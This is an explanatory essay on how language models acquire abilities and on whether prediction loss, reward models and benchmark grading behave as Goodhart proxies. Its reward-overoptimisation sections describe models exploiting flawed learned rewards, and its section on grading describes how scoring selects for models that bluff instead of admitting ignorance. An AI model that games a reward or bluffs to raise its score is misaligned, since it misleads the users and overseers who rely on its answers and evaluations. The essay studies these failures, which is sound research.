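A chat assistant that solves a problem by tracking a position may have learned to track it during reinforcement learning, because correct solutions earned a reward. Next-token prediction might have supplied all of the ability, some of it, or only the raw material.

A model that reasons in text before answering can write out the board after every move and read it back. The board is then in the context and is no longer a latent variable, so the model needs an internal representation only for one update at a time. If the model has access to tools, it could use a chess program to track the board and choose moves. Sol's rating may therefore show very little about what its activations contain after it reads a list of moves.

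Later training may also make an ability harder to reach, as possibly happened with chess in GPT-4, so a poor score from a chat assistant doesn't show that pretraining failed to produce the ability. To find out, researchers would have to run the same probes and interventions on a model before and after its later training. They can do this with open models such as OLMo, whose developers publish both versions.

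Base models alone provide decent but modest evidence for abstraction in general text. This evidence consists of the Llama-2 probes, results from one neuron on three prompts, and a small model trained on one narrow kind of text. The more impressive demonstrations, such as swapping Texas for California, all involve assistants, which are trained further after pretraining. That later training seems unlikely to have created the concept of Texas, since it is short compared with pretraining and has little to do with geography. It could more easily have taught a model to chain facts together or to plan a line of verse.

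### A structure encoded but not used

The Llama-2 and Claude studies concern things that models learned during pretraining. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, studied structure that is new and appears only in the prompt. They placed 16 or 25 unrelated words on a grid or along a line, without showing the model the layout. The prompt listed words from this layout, for instance by moving at random from one word to a neighbouring one. Once the list was long enough, the model's vectors for the words were arranged like the layout, as Park and colleagues had found in 2025.

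Lepori and colleagues then tested whether four open models could use the arrangement. The models usually chose a valid neighbour when the list was at the start of their own reply and they only had to continue it. They did much worse when the same list was in the user's message and they had to begin a new reply. Their vectors reflected the layout equally well in both cases, and longer lists didn't solve the problem.

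In the second task, the prompt followed the list with examples of a rule, such as matching each word with the word two steps below it, and then gave a new word to match. The models reached about 40% accuracy on the 16-word grid and did badly on most other layouts. Some models got over 75% when the prompt directly stated each word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle. The vectors for the words matched the layout less well in the examples of the rule than in the list, so the arrangement apparently didn't carry over to the part of the prompt where the models had to use it.

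Someone probing these models would have concluded that they had a map of the grid. In a sense they did, but it helped them do little besides continue the walk. Lepori and colleagues call a state "inert" when a model encodes it but doesn't use it for the task at hand. The leading reasoning models did better on the matching task, perhaps because they could write the layout down, but they still made many mistakes.

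All four open models had gone through instruction training, so the results don't show directly how a base model would behave. Still, one might expect this pattern from next-token training. The models did best when the test looked like ordinary pretraining, where it is useful to continue a pattern immediately. Pretraining text less often contains a new layout followed by a question that requires looking at it from a different angle. A state that forms because it helps predict the next word may be available only for that purpose until training rewards another use.

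## Whether prediction loss is a proxy subject to Goodhart's law

Developers usually lower prediction loss to get a model that knows things, reasons well or has learned general rules, because lower loss has tended to improve these abilities. The models that could continue a walk across a grid but couldn't answer questions about the grid show that it doesn't always do so. A more serious worry is that pushing the loss down hard could itself weaken the link between the loss and the abilities people want.

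### Goodhart's law and its variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four variants. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates one of them with a team that drafts basketball players on height alone, and the example stretches to the others:

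| Variant | What goes wrong | Choosing players by height |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for its errors | The tallest applicants play less well than their height suggests |
| Extremal | Extreme values of the proxy lie where the old relationship no longer holds | Someone 2.5 metres tall may have trouble running |
| Causal | Acting on the proxy doesn't affect the goal | The coach buys thicker shoes |
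| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | Applicants hide lifts in their shoes |

The regressional variant is unavoidable with an imperfect measure, but it can be mild. Suppose that a measure $M$ is the goal $G$ plus independent noise $Z$, and that both are normally distributed with mean zero. Then

$$E[G\mid M=m]=m\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the goal and the error have equal variance, the goal still improves whenever the measure does, but only half as much. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this changes if very large errors are common enough. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the highest scores come mostly from huge errors, and among those scores, higher ones go with worse results on the goal.

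A proxy can correlate imperfectly with a goal before anyone optimises it. Showing a Goodhart effect requires evidence that the correlation weakens as optimisation gets stronger. Whether that happens to prediction loss depends on the goal, which could be matching the distribution of text, producing true and competent answers, or learning general internal rules.

### Matching the distribution of text

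Suppose that after some context the next token is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. A model that gives "yes" probability $q$ has an average loss of

$$L(q)=-0.7\log_2 q-0.3\log_2(1-q)$$

| Probability given to "yes" | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 |
| 0.7 | 0.881 |
| 0.9 | 1.103 |
| 0.99 | 2.003 |

Average loss is lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities, so overconfidence raises the loss. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Some plausible rules are not proper, such as scoring the model by the probability it gave to the token that came next. If one token has a true probability of 0.7 and another has 0.3, predicting those probabilities would score 0.58 on average, while complete certainty in the likelier token would score 0.70, so the rule would encourage overconfidence.

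For a true distribution $p$ and a model's distribution $q$, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$L=H(p)+D(p\,\Vert\,q)$$

$H(p)$ is the uncertainty in the text itself, which no model can reduce. $D(p\,\Vert\,q)$, the relative entropy, is zero if $p$ and $q$ are identical and positive otherwise. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) uses relative entropy to define how good a language model is. Nobody knows $p$ for human language, so developers measure the average loss on a very large sample instead.

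On unlimited fresh text, then, the loss differs from this goal only by a constant. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a constant error as its example of a harmless flaw in a proxy, because it does not change how the options rank.

The loss also penalizes systematic overconfidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. If the model gives these texts too much or too little probability in total, scaling that total towards the correct value lowers the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end up roughly calibrated at that threshold.

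A predictor might also lower its loss by making the text easier to predict, which would be a causal Goodhart effect. The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains that ordinary pretraining doesn't encourage this because the text already exists and the model's predictions don't change it. (GPT-4 wrote most of the wording, which the post's author endorsed.) Suppose "yes" always ends a document, while "no" leads to a long, unpredictable explanation. Giving "yes" extra probability wouldn't shorten any document in the training data, so it would only make that prediction worse.

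This protection weakens when models train on text that other models wrote. If a model writes repetitive text, later models trained on that text could reach a lower loss without learning anything more about the world.

Real training also uses a finite sample. A model can memorise it, so that the loss on the training text falls while the loss on new text rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, regard such overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on the sample and the goal is to do well on new data. Measuring the loss on held-out text reveals overfitting. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, note that the gap between training loss and held-out loss is typically small in pretraining because the corpora are so large. But the held-out text has to be new to the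 model, and a developer could cheat by training on it to get an impressive score.

### Why learned rewards are easier to exploit

The standard demonstration of Goodhart's law in language models uses a reward model as the target rather than prediction loss. A reward model is a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and developers often optimise a language model against one after pretraining. Gao and colleagues measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with six billion weights as the "gold" standard in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, and optimised language models against the proxies.

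One of their methods, best-of-$n$, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. As $n$ grew, the gold score rose and then fell, following

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the relative entropy between the optimised model's answers and the original model's. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d=\alpha/\beta$. Reinforcement learning gave a different curve with the same rise and fall. Larger proxies reduced the damage, as did more training data for them.

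Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, optimisation can produce answers far longer than any in that data, at lengths where adding more doesn't improve them. In this setup, the language model generates the answers that the proxy scores, so optimisation favours answers that the proxy overrates. Pretraining uses fixed texts and no learned scoring model.

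Later work suggests that this problem is persistent but not universal. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of feedback with a new reward model each time. Over-optimisation shrank, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the same problem across training methods and model sizes. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which a flawed proxy can also lead to steady improvement, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery.

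### Truth and competence

A model that matches human text perfectly also reproduces its mistakes. Suppose 80% of writers complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" and 20% with "Sydney". A model that reproduces these proportions has an average loss of 0.72 bits. A model that assigns 99% probability to "Canberra" and 1% to "Sydney" has a loss of 1.34 bits, although it is right far more often.

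The model with the lower loss may still encode the right answer. Information about which answer is correct and which kinds of writer get it wrong helps a model predict who will write "Sydney", just as estimating the players' skill helped the chess models. A false statement from a base model may be a good prediction of what a mistaken writer would say, so it doesn't show that the model lacks the fact.

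Resnik makes a similar argument about bias. Nurses in America today are healthcare workers, are likely to wear blue clothing at work, and are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what "nurse" means, and the second is a harmless fact about the present. The third may also be true, but it would be wrong to assume from this that a woman in a dress at a party is a nurse. Prediction treats all three as regularities to learn, because the loss doesn't distinguish meanings from contingent facts or acceptable inferences from unacceptable ones.

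Resnik concludes that harmful bias is inevitable in language models as developers currently build them. The argument about the loss seems right, but the conclusion must also hold after later training, which Kalai and colleagues say reduces some copied errors, such as common misconceptions. Resnik answers that such training can leave the underlying bias in place. In a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, models described African Americans positively when asked directly but still showed prejudice against their dialect.

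When a language model copies human errors, the cause is mostly a mismatch between the proxy and the goal that was there before any optimisation, but the errors could become a Goodhart effect. Early in training, a model that predicts text better also produces less nonsense, so truth and prediction improve together. Once the model has learned the facts, part of the remaining improvement may come from predicting exactly where people get them wrong. A lower loss would then mean more false answers to questions that most writers answer incorrectly.

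### Errors from clean text

Kalai and colleagues argue that base models would make false statements even if every training text were true. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

If a model has no information about someone's birthday and the text is about to state a date, its best prediction is roughly 1/365 for every day of the year. This prediction has a loss of 8.5 bits, and no other prediction does better on average. The distribution accurately reflects the model's lack of information. But a program that generates text has to pick one token at a time, so it states a single date as if it were a fact.

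How often this happens depends on how many facts are rare. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an early form of this result, and Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and to the answer "I don't know". With high probability, the error rate is at least

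$$s-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where $s$ is the share of facts that appear once, $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, $E$ is 364. If $s$ is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, a hundred million examples give a minimum error rate of about 18%. With ten thousand examples, the third term is about 0.9, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

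The theorem assumes facts with no pattern behind them, but other errors occur because the model represents the problem badly. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because its tokens are pieces of words rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in text before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

False statements are still avoidable. A program that answered from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never invent a birthday, but it would predict ordinary text very poorly. A perfect model of error-free text wouldn't invent one either, though learning it would take an impractical amount of data. More data brings a model closer to that ideal and reduces both its loss and its errors, so these errors aren't a Goodhart effect, though they do show that a low loss doesn't guarantee true statements.

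### What evaluation rewards

Kalai and colleagues give a separate reason why false statements persist through later training. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, more than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, and the tenth can give some credit for abstaining.

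They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. The 30% guess is then worth

$$0.3-0.7\times9=-6$$

points, so the model should say that it doesn't know. In general, answering pays only when the chance of being right is greater than $t$.

Benchmark grading is a much better example of Goodhart's law than pretraining. If two models have the same knowledge but one always guesses when unsure, the guessing model gets the higher score, so developers who select models by benchmark results will tend to select for bluffing. This incentive comes from benchmark accuracy, which isn't a proper scoring rule for uncertainty, rather than from the prediction loss. OpenAI's charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice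 questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

### Rare skills and average loss

If the goal is a general internal rule, the difficulty is the same as with the culprit's name in the detective novel: a large saving on a rare token barely changes the average. Suppose that a rule matters at one token in 10,000 and saves five bits there. Learning it lowers the loss by

$$\frac{5}{10{,}000}=0.0005$$

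bits per token. A model with a loss of 2.5 bits would reach 2.4995. Nobody could tell from that number whether the model had learned the rule or had become slightly better at placing commas.

But the training signal is stronger than the average suggests. Whenever the rule matters, a model without it makes a large error, and training adjusts the weights in response. A corpus of a trillion tokens contains 100 million such occasions, and the rule would save 500 million bits over all of them, or about 60 megabytes. A simple rule takes far less than that to describe. Training on prediction loss can therefore produce a skill even when its effect is hard to see in the loss curve.

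The incentive to learn a rule shrinks as the rule matters less often. A rule that matters once in a billion tokens would come up about a thousand times in a trillion tokens and save 5,000 bits in total. A model might then do better to store a few common cases and use the remaining capacity for something else.

The forum commenter ws27a claims that training on prediction alone "cannot and will never" give a model a reason to learn a reliable method for playing chess or any other game. The commenter predicts that a GPT model given a completely novel game will eventually play an illegal move, and that newer versions will only take longer to do so. The adversarial tests of chess models fit this prediction so far.

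Prediction loss always gives a model some incentive to learn the rules better, because any probability it gives to an illegal move raises its loss when a legal move follows. But that incentive can be extremely weak. For a model that already plays well in ordinary games, perfect legality would reduce loss by about 0.002 bits per move, by the earlier estimate. If one in 10,000 tokens of a general corpus were a chess move, a trillion tokens would contain 100 million moves, and perfect legality would reduce the total loss by only about 25 kilobytes. A program that lists legal moves could fit in 25 kilobytes, but training would have to find the equivalent in a network's weights while thousands of other improvements compete for the same capacity.

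The loss also doesn't directly reward handling positions that never appear in the text. A model will handle them correctly only if the method it learned for familiar positions happens to work on them too. ws27a would prefer a different objective, but the networks trained to predict the board directly also did worse in random games. ws27a is right that prediction doesn't guarantee a robust algorithm, but many other objectives wouldn't guarantee one either if applied to the same games.

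### When a lower loss doesn't help

A lower loss usually goes with better performance. Liu and colleagues call the correlation with performance on later tasks generally strong, which is why developers use the loss to compare models. They also cite theoretical work showing that, under certain assumptions, a model that predicts text well will also do well on other tasks. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested saved copies of the open model OLMo-1B and found that the base model kept improving on every task they tried as pretraining went on.

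The exceptions are informative because they fail in different ways.

Stöckl (2021), in *Watching a Language Model Learning Chess*, trained three sizes of GPT-2 on about 100,000, 577,000 or 2.2 million chess games. Perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, fell fastest with the smallest set. The models trained on that set looked best by this measure, but they produced fewer legal moves before their first mistake than models trained on more games. All the models struggled after ten random moves, averaging only a few legal moves, and more training games helped there too.

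The likely explanation is overfitting. A model trained for the same time on fewer games trains on each one more often and can memorise it. Stöckl doesn't say whether the perplexity figures come from games held out of training. If they come from the training games, this is the finite-sample Goodhart effect, and measuring perplexity on held-out games should remove most of it. If they come from held-out games, the result is more troubling, because a model that predicted human moves better would have learned the rules less well.

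Liu and colleagues trained models to fill in a missing token, a task similar to next-token prediction. They generated the text themselves, so they knew the lowest possible loss. Among models that had practically reached it, larger ones did better on later tasks than smaller ones with the same loss. Models also kept improving on those tasks when training continued after the loss had levelled off.

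Liu and colleagues also considered a lookup table that represents each text by the correct probabilities for the missing token. Its predictions are perfect, but a simple classifier did better when given a trained network's internal vectors than when given these probabilities. They attribute the difference partly to the random choice of examples at each training step, which favours "flat" solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Among models with equal loss, the flatter ones did better on later tasks.

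Further optimisation helped and the relationship didn't collapse, so this isn't a Goodhart effect. Models that differed in other ways could no longer be told apart by their loss. The same is true of the swings Wen and colleagues found in OLMo3-32B while its loss looked stable.

People read unexpected words more slowly, so psychologists compare reading times with a model's surprisal, which is the loss on a single word. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) describes earlier studies in which models with lower perplexity predicted reading times better. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times* (Oh, 2023) systematically varied model size and training data, and found that most models of a contemporary size fitted human reading times best after about two billion training tokens. With more training, their predictions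 became less like people's.

The curve has the shape of an extremal Goodhart effect. A plausible reason is that a model trained on far more text than anyone could read predicts rare names and facts better than a human reader does. But developers weren't trying to imitate readers, so they didn't fail at their own goal. The curve shows a Goodhart effect only for psychologists who assume that a better predictor of text must also be a better model of a reader.

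The strongest candidate for a Goodhart effect is in fine-tuning, because developers do want models that perform well after it. Springer and colleagues gave saved copies of OLMo-1B the same further training on instructions. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens had been a better base model than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but after fine-tuning it did worse by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and about 2% on standard benchmarks.

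To find out why, they trained small models from scratch for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to their weights. The noise did more damage to models that had trained longer. The loss after adding noise fell at first, because the gains from extra pretraining outweighed this growing sensitivity, but it eventually began to rise. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, gave the same pattern. Smaller adjustments delayed the damage but also limited what the model could learn from fine-tuning.

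This looks like a Goodhart effect. Lowering the base model's loss improved the finished model up to a point and then made it worse, because continued optimisation made the weights easier to disrupt. But the evidence for this comes only from small models. OLMo-7B showed no decline at up to 3 trillion tokens, though that is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger model may not have trained long enough to reach its turning point. Developers can't detect that point from the base model's loss, so they would have to fine-tune copies saved during training to find it.
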